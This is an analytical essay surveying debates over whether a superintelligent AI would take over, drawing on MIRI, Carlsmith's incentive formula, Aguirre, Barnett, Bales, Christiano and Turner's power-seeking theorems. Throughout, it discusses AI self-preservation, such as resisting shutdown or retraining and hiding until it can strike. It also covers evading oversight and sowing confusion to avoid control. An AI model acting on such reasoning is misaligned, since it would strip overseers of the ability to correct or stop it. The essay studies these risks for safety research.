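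Having many ways to take power helps an AI less if a failed attempt can give it away. Twenty independent attempts with a 10 percent chance each would give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. But if the AI makes its attempts one after another, and each failure has an even chance of getting it shut down for good, its chance of ever succeeding is at most about 18 percent, however many attempts it plans. MIRI's answer is that a superintelligence would hide until it could strike decisively. That may be right, but its success would then depend mostly on secrecy and less on the number of available strategies.

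### Predicting the winner

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people can predict that a superintelligence would win without knowing what it would do. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of their book's online supplement, they point out that someone who plays Stockfish can easily predict that it will win but can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does.

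This is true of chess, and it shows that an opponent whose moves are unpredictable can still have a predictable effect. But people know that Stockfish wins because they have seen it win a vast number of games, nearly all from the same starting position, with equal pieces on both sides. Nobody has seen a superintelligence try to take control of the world. It would also start with few resources, since people own the money, the weapons and the computers it runs on.

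Handicap chess is a fairer comparison, and the evidence from it has shifted toward MIRI's view. An older essay, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, estimated that DeepMind's AlphaZero would play at a rating of about 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster should reliably beat it easily. (On the usual Elo scale, a grandmaster is rated about 2500, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent expects to score about 76 percent.) Programmers have since built versions of the open-source engine Leela for handicap games. By late 2025, a human had to be close to an international master, one title below grandmaster, to break even with Leela in fast games that it started without its queen.

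Slower games are a better test of human judgement. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook and its opponents had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. The opponents ranged from strong club players to an international master and played for prize money. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The online records are weaker evidence because they may overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning regularly tend to stop or switch to a harder setting.

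Superior skill can therefore make up for a serious material disadvantage, at least against strong amateurs, but not for every disadvantage. The project estimates that at slow time limits Leela would score about 50% without a rook against an international master, and about 50% without a knight against a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. The very best humans would still be favourites with an extra knight.

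Time also makes a great difference. In games of about three minutes a side, Leela played without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top fifty and won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. The project estimates that the slower games are worth about 600 rating points to humans. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a similar effect in games where the engine gave up its queen for a knight. The engine scored over 86 percent against strong titled players until the organiser allowed them one extra second per move, and eventually the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong beat it by 20 points to 14. This suggests that people gain a lot against a faster AI if they can force it to wait for them.

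The chess analogy understates a superintelligence's advantage over humans in some ways and overstates it in others. An engine can't hide a piece, because both players see the whole board, and it can't persuade an opponent's piece to change sides. But the humans in these matches couldn't stop the game, and the rules barred them from using a computer. With an extra rook and advice from Stockfish, they would win almost every time. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether people facing a superintelligence could rely on other AIs for advice.

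Strong engines also have blind spots. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives a blocked position that Stockfish rates as winning, though a human can easily see it is a draw. The world is also less predictable than a chessboard. An objection on the LessWrong page *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* is that in a chaotic system, extra intelligence helps only on average over a long time and may not decide a single contest. Even a brilliant meteorologist can't say whether it will rain on this day next year. This counts against any plan that depends on a long chain of exact predictions, but it matters less if the AI can wait for a good moment or choose a plan that works under most conditions.

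### Apes, horses and conquistadors

Humans control the future of the other great apes, although a gorilla is much stronger than a person. The apes couldn't have foreseen guns or logging, and they lost their forests without having to provoke humans. The lesson for AI is that a large difference in general ability can matter more than strength, and that the less capable side may suffer even if no one wishes it harm. MIRI gives horses as another example of harm without ill will. People stopped keeping most horses, and turned the surplus into glue, once cars did the work better.

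But apes didn't build humans, so they couldn't inspect a human's brain, choose what it learned or keep it locked up while they tested it. Early humans could also feed themselves, whereas an AI needs electricity, spare parts and chips that people supply. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient when it has the factories, mines and robots to keep growing without human labour. A superintelligence that killed everyone before then would soon stop running. One that still needed people might nevertheless gain the power to kill, or kill many people while keeping others at work, so its dependence is a bigger obstacle to causing extinction than to gaining the power to kill.

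Small forces that conquered large states are a closer match, because they started out far outnumbered. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* concludes from history that a smarter and better organised newcomer usually remakes a place to suit itself. In the 1530s, Francisco Pizarro and a few hundred Spaniards ambushed the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had about 40,000 soldiers nearby and thought he had little to fear. They took a huge ransom in gold and then executed him.

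These cases show that a newcomer can take over without being stronger than everybody else combined, and that it can gain a lot from its opponents' quarrels. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists internal divisions among the reasons for the Spanish victories, alongside boldness, guns and horses, and describes Pizarro making alliances with local peoples on the way to Cuzco. Hernán Cortés also had local allies against the Aztecs. The allies' leaders fought beside him for their own reasons and couldn't know that they were helping to found a Spanish colony. A company or government might similarly support an AI against its own rivals.

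The role of Cortés's local allies also supports the sceptics' case. They had their own weapons and chose to use them for him, so much of his power was granted, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The Spaniards also had swords, horses and bodies when they landed, while an AI would have to obtain any physical means after it arrived. And they brought smallpox, which killed thousands in the Aztec capital. According to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, the disease did as much as military resources and strategy to let Cortés take the city. Disease wasn't always necessary, since the Portuguese seized major ports around the Indian Ocean without its help, but ports are much smaller conquests than empires.

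The examples of Cortés and Pizarro also suffer from selection bias, since people remember them because they won. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and similar equipment, and only four of them reached Mexico. The conquests make it believable that a small force with a moderate advantage could take over, but they are poor evidence that it nearly always would.

### Control Inversion

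Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming the AI is hostile. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that as AI becomes more autonomous, it stops being a tool that gives power to the people who run it and starts to absorb power from them. It concludes that whoever builds the first superintelligence wouldn't control it for long, if at all.

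His main illustration is a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the speed of her growing company. If she sleeps for eight hours, nearly seventeen days pass at the office. Even perfectly loyal staff can't leave every decision waiting that long. In Clark's (2025) account of the analogy in *Import AI 435*, they would find well-meaning ways to work around her until the company mostly ran itself. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this "quite persuasive".

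Aguirre makes three arguments. First, if the AI's goals conflict with those of its operators, they have to compete for control with something faster and more strategic than they are. Second, even if its goals match theirs, it is so much faster and more complex than they are that their control is impossible or meaningless. Third, competition pushes companies to delegate more to AI and to skimp on the measures that might keep them in charge.

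Aguirre uses "meaningful human control" to mean that people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on what it does, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. An AI that nobody fully understood would fail this demanding standard even if people could reliably switch it off. So even if Aguirre is right that people would lose control in this sense, it doesn't follow that the AI would have the means to kill. Similarly, the slow executive has lost touch with her company but may still be the only person who can sign certain contracts.

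Another reply, from AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, is that people haven't generally lost power by owning software far better than themselves at its job. A bank's computers make many decisions that no banker could check in time, but the bankers still run the bank. This is only partly reassuring, because those computers don't make long-term plans or decide what the bank should do next. Aguirre's argument is strongest where companies would let AI do both. He also describes a possible way to keep control that MIRI treats as a distant hope. Developers might build mathematically verified systems with extreme care and expand their abilities gradually, though he says this would take a near-complete reversal of current practice.

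### Does anyone have to name the path?

Sceptics often ask exactly how the AI would do it. Marcus said in September 2026 that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing everybody. People who expect disaster reply that a weaker player can't be expected to work out a stronger player's plan. An eleventh-century general facing a future army couldn't have predicted its aircraft, but he would still have lost. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), those who hold this view consider it impossible to predict precisely what would happen after a superintelligence escaped human control.

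The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book illustrates this view with the story of a takeover. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the particular technologies in the story's last chapter speculative. They are more confident that a superintelligence would push technology close to the limits of physics, whatever devices it chose. Critics who refute one scenario therefore haven't refuted the view.

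The reply is a good answer to anyone who treats the lack of a detailed plan as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that a winning plan exists. In chess, a player with only a king left can't checkmate anyone, however skilled they are, and a beginner can know this without foreseeing any moves. To predict that a player will win, one first has to know that the position can be won. For an AI in a data centre, that requires showing that some route leads from the connections it actually has to a way of killing people, even if nobody can say which route it would take.

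*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls deploying power-seeking AI an unacceptable risk even if nobody can identify the specific paths by which it would gain power. That is reasonable, because even a 5 percent chance of it gaining power can be unacceptable. But someone who puts the chance at 90 percent or more needs evidence that the AI would have many routes to power and that people couldn't close most of them.

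In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport warns readers not to mistake conviction for correctness, and says engineers can make reasonable predictions from the evidence of actual systems. If the reply to every blocked route is that a superintelligence would find another, no evidence could count against the claim that it would take power.

The full claim can't be tested safely, since that would require building a superintelligence and seeing whether it takes power, but many parts of it can. Researchers can measure whether stronger models get around a fixed set of restrictions more often, and whether better restrictions reverse that increase. MIRI should become less confident if, year after year, large gains in capability did little to help models get around well-designed limits, and the sceptics should become less confident if each new generation broke out despite better limits.

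MIRI's defenders doubt that people would learn enough from such tests. On LessWrong, one of them compared AI to a dragon that a city raises from a hatchling. Whatever the keepers learn from the small dragon, they must get things right the first time it is strong enough to burn the city. He supposed that two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. Careful people might notice twelve in advance and imagine another six, which leaves six surprises. A critic accepted that the two stages differ but denied that this makes failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The differences matter only if they affect the safeguard. The analogy shows that tests on weaker systems can't provide a guarantee, but an estimate above 90 percent is justified only if those tests are nearly useless.

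### How much the view assumes

MIRI grants that creators could keep a superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground with no network connection or human contact. It thinks nobody would, because such a machine would be useless and companies build AI to change the world. "Almost regardless" therefore means regardless of any precautions that still leave the AI useful, so the view depends on what creators want nearly as much as the sceptics' view does. MIRI expects a superintelligence to take power even if the cautious companies stop and only one careless company carries on.

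The view assumes that any access that lets an AI do valuable work would also let it take power. This is easy to believe if the AI runs a company or a laboratory, but less so if it can only send out mathematical proofs, which a simple program then checks. The people who receive the proofs might still misuse the mathematics, but the AI would have very few ways to take power.

The assumptions about oversight are just as strong. People must fail to notice the danger in time, or be unable to stop because they have come to depend on the AI. The weaker AIs they use as guards must also fail, or help the system they are guarding. MIRI considers it unsound to use AIs with unreliable goals to align a superintelligence, but a guard has an easier job because it only has to raise the alarm once, while the AI still needs its creators' computers.

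## The view that it depends on the AI's incentives

Some researchers think a takeover is a real possibility whose likelihood depends on what the AI wants, what else it could do and what it would lose if an attempt failed. MIRI expects a superintelligence to seize power because power would help it with almost any goal. But people often pass up useful things because they would have to give up too much to get them or because they are happy enough without them, and these researchers think the same could be true of an AI.

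The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has worked out this view in the most detail. He complains that people who invoke instrumental convergence often stop once they have shown that an AI would have some use for power. Most employees have some use for their company's money too, but don't steal it. Carlsmith admits that his own earlier work partly made the same mistake.

### What it takes to try

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sets out conditions that must hold before an AI would rationally try to take over. Some of them concern planning. The AI has to be able to compare plans by their likely results, and its behaviour has to come from such comparisons. A language model might be able to write an excellent plan without choosing its own words by comparing their likely results. The AI also has to stick to its plan, and a takeover has to be among the plans it considers.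 People with everyday goals, such as fetching a coffee, don't normally consider seizing power to achieve them.

The AI's goals must also concern what happens in the world, and extend far enough into the future that it has time to gain power and then use it. An AI that only wants to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes might not be able to steal computers in time for them to help.

Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet most of these conditions, because customers will want assistants that can design an experiment or run a business. He is less sure how far ahead such AIs will look. Many valuable jobs are short, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the entire future. But some jobs, such as managing a pension, last for years, and training might accidentally give an AI longer-term goals. An AI that learned to avoid harm, for example, might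 come to care about harm in the distant future.

The remaining condition is that the AI prefers its best takeover plan to its best plan without a takeover. In a February 2025 revision of the framework, Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, how badly she wants to avoid getting caught, and how content she is with her job and salary.

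### The odds an AI would need

A little algebra shows how these factors combine. Let S be the value the AI puts on a successful takeover, after subtracting for anything it dislikes about the way it gets there. Let F be the value of a failed attempt, and A the value of its best peaceful option. If the AI thinks an attempt would succeed with probability p, the attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. That is more than A when

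p > (A − F) / (S − F)

The AI prefers a takeover only if its chance of success is higher than the right-hand side. The units are arbitrary, so in the examples below most successful takeovers have a value of 100 and most failures have a value of 0.

| The AI's situation | S | F | A | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a tolerable peaceful option | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40% |
| Has a very good peaceful option | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
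| Has a tolerable option but dreads failure | 100 | −100 | 40 | 70% |
| Has a tolerable option but dislikes what a takeover involves | 80 | 0 | 40 | 50% |
| Expects its creators to replace it | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5% |

Raising the value of the peaceful option from 40 to 90 more than doubles the odds of success the AI needs to justify trying to take power, even though power is worth just as much to it as before. So an AI whose goals conflict with its creators' could still leave them in charge because trying to take power isn't worth the risk.

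Creators can influence most of these numbers. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control (shaping what an AI wants) from option control (shaping what it can do). Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that theft is wrong and by making it difficult. He thinks AI researchers have concentrated too much on two extremes: an AI that people could trust with unlimited power, and restrictions that would contain an AI with the worst possible motives. Fairly good motives and fairly good restrictions might be enough together, as they usually are among humans.

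The last row of the table implies that the usual response to a model with the wrong goals, retraining or deleting it, could make that model more dangerous, at least until the company has finished. If the company plans to do either, a peaceful future may be worth little more to the model than a failed rebellion, so even a rebellion with little chance of success becomes attractive.

The formula assumes that the AI weighs outcomes by their probability, which Carlsmith accepts is a simplification. Creators also can't observe S, F or A directly, so the formula is more useful for explaining what would make a takeover attractive than for predicting one. Because p is the AI's own estimate, an AI that overrated itself might try too early and fail, which would at least give people a warning.

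### When takeover is easy

The protection is much weaker if the AI has an overwhelming advantage. If its chance of success is 99 percent, even the AI with a very good peaceful option, whose threshold was 90 percent, would choose to take over. Making failure much worse hardly helps, because failure is so unlikely. If F falls from 0 to −100, that AI's threshold rises only to 95 percent, still below its chance of success.

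An AI's scruples also protect people less when it has an overwhelming advantage. Suppose its creators have taught it not to lie. That may stop it if its only way to take over involves lying. But if it has a thousand ways to take over, it can probably find one that it doesn't consider lying. Similarly, an AI with a rule against killing might have no rule against designing another AI that kills.

Carlsmith argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's classic case for expecting disaster relies heavily on takeover being this easy. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI that only has to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. If there were even a 1 percent chance that the attempt would end with somebody destroying the paperclip, the AI would do better not to try.

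Some AIs might not try to take over even if they were nearly certain to succeed. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the week with his family. He wouldn't leave home for a month of hacking and building just to be slightly surer of the paperclip. Taking over might also ruin what the AI hoped to gain. A person might like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but not if they had to reduce it to a nuclear wasteland first. These cases can be dismissed only if the AI could take over without giving up anything else it wanted, which would require it to be even more powerful.

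Carlsmith thinks it is far from obvious that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage, though he finds it "disturbingly plausible" if AI abilities rise extremely fast. By the time it was built, slightly weaker AIs would already have spent time improving computer security and testing the systems that monitor it, and rival companies would have powerful AIs of their own. But those other AIs might cooperate with the superintelligence or stop obeying people at the same time, especially if companies had trained them in similar ways.

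He therefore expects the world to reach what he calls a global vulnerability condition, in which people stay in charge only because their restrictions on AIs hold or because the AIs choose not to seek power. The incentive view isn't reassuring, mainly because if the restrictions fail and only good intentions remain, an AI may be one decision away from gaining the power to kill.

### Carlsmith's six premises

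Carlsmith had tried to quantify the danger a few years earlier, while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true |
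|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AIs that plan, understand how to gain power, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
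| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | About 5% |

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent. He never claimed the estimate was very precise. In 2021 his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and when he used low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent.

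If we assume a superintelligence exists, the first two premises can be set aside. Multiplying the probabilities of the next three gives about a 10 percent chance of disempowerment. That figure is only a rough guide, partly because the systems he considers need to surpass humans at only some important tasks. He said his estimate would rise if one assumed sufficiently advanced AI.

He put the chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to the loss of human control at only 40 percent, because losing control would be so much worse. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. People could respond to such a disaster with recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on certain systems, much as some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. But they might have too little time if AI was improving very fast, and a patient AI might cause no early disaster for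 them to learn from.

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so his estimate already allows for the common objection that the premises aren't independent. But he concedes that people find it hard to take such assumptions fully into account. If AIs have already done a trillion dollars of damage, then alignment has proved difficult, companies have used unsafe systems anyway, and early warnings haven't stopped them, all of which makes the next failure more likely. If the fourth and fifth probabilities were 85 and 70 percent, the total would be about 12 percent, more than twice the original figure.

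Long chains of premises can also push an estimate down because people are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability. Carlsmith tested this by compressing the argument into three premises, and still got about 5 percent. But he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version, so the test is weak evidence. The estimate also leaves out some routes to catastrophe, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He also gave reasons the estimate might be too high. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, and very specific pictures of the future are usually wrong.

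### Trade, law and compromise

People who expect a takeover might greatly underestimate an AI's peaceful options. In a comment on Carlsmith's framework, the researcher Matthew Barnett argues that an AI with strange goals could usually pursue them more efficiently within the law. An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, then sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. A war would destroy much of what the AI hoped to gain and give everyone else, including AIs with different goals, a reason to fight back. If it lost, it could expect severe punishment.

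Barnett doesn't assume that AIs will be weak, kind or bad at cooperating. He thinks any future conflicts will probably set one mixture of humans and AIs against another. He also argues that if powerful agents always had good reason to attack those who didn't share their values, as the standard argument implies, history would contain far more attempts at conquest than it does. As an example, he notes that nobody has violently disempowered him, even though he disagrees with almost everyone about something.

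Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, adds a comparison with nations, which can often get the products of one another's labour more cheaply by trade than by war. Trade may also discourage attack, because a war would interrupt it, but the evidence he cites on this is mixed. Trade between two countries seems to make war between them less likely, but trade with many countries can make it more likely, since each country then depends less on any particular partner. An AI that could trade with many other AIs might similarly care less about losing its human customers.

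The main reply is that trade and law protect people best among rough equals. Barnett is safe among stronger people partly because police, courts and armies would punish an attacker. Trade also protects people only if they have something to offer. If an AI could do every job better and more cheaply than a person, human labour might be worth less to it than the land and energy needed to keep the person alive, just as horses' work became worth less than their upkeep. Carlsmith thought it unwise to rely on AIs having strategic reasons to be nice if they were much more powerful than humans.

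Powerful AIs might still want laws to settle disputes among themselves, but those laws needn't protect humans. European colonists respected one another's property deeds while taking land from the people who already lived on it. Humans would be safer if the AIs' security relied on the same courts and property rights that protect humans, so that no AI could ignore human claims without threatening everyone else's. That would depend on how people and AIs arrange the economy beforehand.

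Barnett also argues that even a very easy takeover might not be worth attempting. A stronger party gets better terms in a negotiation, so as a takeover gets easier, the peaceful option may also improve. In the formula, A could rise almost as high as S. If S is 100 and A is 99.5, an AI that values failure at 0 would refuse even a 99 percent chance of success. But a peaceful settlement worth 99.5 percent as much to the AI as conquest may not leave much for anyone else.

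The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects that lawful methods can kill people too. He imagines AIs that persuade or pay politicians to legalise heat pollution, then fill the ocean floor with self-replicating factories that boil the seas. Barnett replies that he would count this as violent and unlawful unless bribery were legal and nobody tried to resist. The example is extreme, but it illustrates that laws protect people only while somebody who cares about those people can still write and enforce them.

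Barnett's argument gives a good reason to expect less violence, but much less reason to expect AIs to remain weak. An AI that grew rich legally might own laboratories, robots and power stations, which would give it the means to kill very many people even if it never attempted a takeover. Its creators might have approved each purchase without understanding that together the purchases gave it this power.

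### Would AI power leave people powerless?

Adam Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, asks whether humans would lose power just because AIs gained it. His answer distinguishes two meanings of "power". One is power to do things, such as cure diseases or build factories, which one person can gain without others losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes more able to do what she wants, and so do her patients. The other is power over people, and one person's illegitimate control over another always comes at the other's expense.

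Instrumental convergence is about the power to do things, so even if AIs seek and gain power, it doesn't follow directly that humans will lose it. Bales thinks better arguments can connect the two, and he distinguishes three ways humans might lose power. AIs might dominate people by controlling them illegitimately. They might incapacitate people by taking away what they need to build decent lives, such as food and shelter. Or they might disenfranchise humanity by deciding the direction of civilisation themselves.

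One way an AI might cause these losses is by seeking power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Bales points out that this applies only within a limited range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak AI couldn't control people, and a sufficiently strong one would have little reason to, because it could do all the work itself and would have nothing to fear from them. AIs might pass through the zone as they improved, or the zone might not exist, if any AI strong enough to control people was already too strong to need or fear them.

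The other route is competition for resources. An AI that takes land, energy or minerals can leave people without them even if it never gives anyone an order. This matters most if the AI has what Bales calls a broadly scoped goal, one that covers a vast area and a very long time and can never be fully satisfied. An AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, might try to acquire every resource it could, while one whose goal is to give a customer good advice about a single trade in the next minute would need few resources.

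Bales concludes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky would have a fairly strong case if their assumptions about AI were true, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative. He leans towards scepticism about takeover. But much of his reassurance concerns whether AIs would actively use their control, so it applies less well to whether they would have the power to kill. He accepts that capable AIs that ran crucial military and economic systems, and used them to gain more wealth and political power, could plausibly control people if they wished. He sets that case aside because he thinks it is relatively clear.

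### Reasons to kill and reasons not to

An AI might kill people to remove a threat, since they could switch it off, damage its computers or build a rival. Carlsmith notes that the AI would have some advantages in a fight. A virus that kills humans wouldn't infect it, and it might keep backup copies of itself in many places. It might also have no home territory that people could threaten to destroy in return. Humans have advantages too, especially a world full of equipment designed for their use.

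But killing is rarely the only way to deal with a threat. Governments keep dangerous technologies away from individuals without killing them, and Bales suggests that an AI could do the same to humanity. It might need to control only a few things, such as advanced chips and the software for building other AIs. The motive to kill is probably strongest while people can still win, because the AI could lose if it held back.

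A superintelligent AI might also kill people to get resources. Bales quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Human bodies would supply very few atoms, so farmland, water and energy would matter far more. The AI would want all of them only if it had a goal it could never fully satisfy.

An AI could also give up very little by sparing people. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the light the Sun gives off, so an AI that could build across the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving this planet alone. Bales describes a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the galaxy. The AIs might agree because people had weapons that would make the planet hard to conquer, or because the AIs cared about people a little, which would be enough if they had so little to lose.

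Sparing people would hinder an AI most at the start, because its first factories would be on Earth and waiting to build them elsewhere could delay everything it wanted to do. If it cared nothing about people, even a small delay would be a reason to get rid of them. The argument that an AI would spare people because it would lose little by doing so is therefore much stronger if the AI learned human values imperfectly than if it learned none of them.

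People could also die as a side effect if an AI took over farmland, released too much heat or disrupted the supply of food and medicine. A slight concern for humans might not prevent these deaths, because the AI would have to care enough to notice which systems people depend on, and to limit its building or repair the damage.

These reasons for mercy, and an AI's dependence on human workers while that lasts, make extinction less likely, but they don't do much to stop an AI gaining the power to kill. An AI with no wish to hurt anyone could still want that power to deter people from switching it off. Carlsmith describes a case where an AI controls weapons so destructive that people decide to share power with it instead of fighting. The AI then has the power its creators wanted to deny it, even though nobody has died.

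### Christiano and others who hold the view

Christiano has become the most prominent person to call takeover likely without calling it nearly certain. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he opened by saying there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He meant a world where AIs pursuing their own goals make the important decisions, and even the American president has no more hope of stopping them than an ordinary person has of stopping the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

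He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in such a takeover, either during the transition or soon afterwards if humans could no longer keep their environment habitable. He considers takeover terrible even if nobody dies, because it would end humanity's ability to govern itself.

A few days later, he said in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slowed down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that he thinks a new superintelligence would have more than a 30 percent chance of taking over before the year is out. That is about three times the figure from Carlsmith's 2021 premises, and it doesn't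 include the chance of a later takeover.

Christiano's estimates depend heavily on what people do. He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He fears that if a company later saw its AI going wrong, it would be unable to slow down because a competitor might already have stolen the same system. He also thinks no single current method is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence.

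Others who emphasize incentives are less alarmed. Barnett expects compromise to be attractive even to AIs with very different values, and Bales thinks the evidence is too weak for confident predictions of takeover. Carlsmith is closer to Christiano because he expects the world to become vulnerable to AIs' choices by default, but he thinks people have many ways to influence those choices.

### What this view needs to assume

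On the incentive view, creators need enough influence over training to make an AI fairly content with its role, or reluctant to lie and kill, but they don't need to give it perfect values. They also need to offer it a peaceful future that it expects them to deliver. A company's promise to preserve an old model, or to let it pursue some of its own projects, wouldn't help if the model expected the company to break it. Competitors would have to take similar care, because one badly treated AI with wide access could undo the other companies' efforts.

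This view assumes that a takeover remains difficult. An AI can have useful tools, and even some dangerous ones, as long as it doesn't also have many easy routes to control. Other AIs must make those routes harder without joining a takeover. This is a weaker requirement than the sceptics' hope of keeping dangerous access from AIs altogether, but it may be harder to check, because people would have to judge how likely the AI thought it was to succeed.

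Oversight works partly as a deterrent, so it can help without being perfect. If oversight is the only thing that can defeat a takeover, deterring the AI whose peaceful option was worth 90 requires stopping just over 10 percent of attempts. Deterring the one whose option was worth 40 requires stopping more than 60 percent, and deterring the one that expected its creators to replace it requires stopping more than 95 percent. The AI also has to know that the oversight is this good.

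However, deterrence has to keep working as the AI improves, since an AI that is biding its time can act whenever its chances get better. Carlsmith suggests that other AIs might give it an opening by causing chaos. Christiano worries about the chaos itself. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or officials were abusing it.

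Someone who accepts this framework can conclude that a superintelligence would reliably take over only by assuming that takeover will nearly always be easy or that an AI's peaceful options will nearly always be poor. Treating takeover as a real possibility requires only the much weaker assumption that, at some point, one AI among many will have a fair chance of success and little to lose.

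## Whether most goals give an AI a reason to seek power

MIRI and Carlsmith disagree about how often an AI would try to take over, but both start from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for this idea with examples such as the chess robot. Examples can show that some goals give an AI a reason to seek power, but not that most do, because the person making the argument picks the goals. Since 2019, several researchers have proved versions of the idea mathematically under certain conditions, but critics think those conditions leave out most of what matters.

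### A definition of power

The mathematics uses a simplified model of an agent and its surroundings, called a Markov decision process. The world is always in one of a fixed list of states. In Pac-Man, for example, a state is one arrangement of the player, the ghosts and the remaining pellets. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, or how likely each state is to come next.

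Every state has a reward, a number for how much the agent values being there. The list of rewards, called the reward function, represents the agent's goal. A discount rate between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), represents its patience. A reward one step away counts for γ times its full value, a reward two steps away for γ² times, and so on. An agent with γ near 0 cares about little beyond the next step, while one with γ near 1 cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

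Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used this picture to give power an exact meaning. They began with a common view in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A state therefore gives an agent a lot of power if the agent could do well from there whatever it happened to want:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in that state. V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward, discounted by γ, that an agent with reward function R could collect from s onwards. E is the average over reward functions drawn at random from a chosen distribution.

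Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next, so the reward doesn't reflect any control over the future. The fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step. If γ is 0.9, the weights on all future steps add up to 9, and the fraction is 1/9.

### Shutdown or a choice of three

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three doors, each leading to a different state that it can never leave. The reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the agent is so patient that only the state it ends up in matters.

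An agent in a room with three doors could leave through any of them or be shut down, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best choice therefore avoids shutdown three times in four. With 99 doors, it avoids shutdown 99 times in 100. The agent usually avoids shutdown because shutdown is only one of many possible outcomes, not because it fears death.

The formula for power gives similar numbers. An agent that has shut down can only collect the reward for being shut down, which is 1/2 on average. An agent in the room can pick the best of several random rewards, and the best of three averages 3/4.

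| Doors in the room | Power of being shut down | Power of being in the room | Chance that the best choice avoids shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 99% |

The chance that an agent avoids shutdown depends heavily on how patient it is. If γ is 0.5, the reward for its moment in the room counts for as much as everything afterwards. The chance of avoiding shutdown is then 62.5 percent with three doors and 74.5 percent with 99. An agent that cares only about the next step avoids shutdown half the time, however many doors there are. This supports Carlsmith's point that an AI needs fairly long-term goals before power is much use to it.

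### What the theorems cover

Independent random rewards are a convenient special case. To cover other goals, Turner and colleagues take any list of rewards and consider every way of assigning them to different states. They say something holds for "most" goals if at least as many of these arrangements favour it as oppose it.

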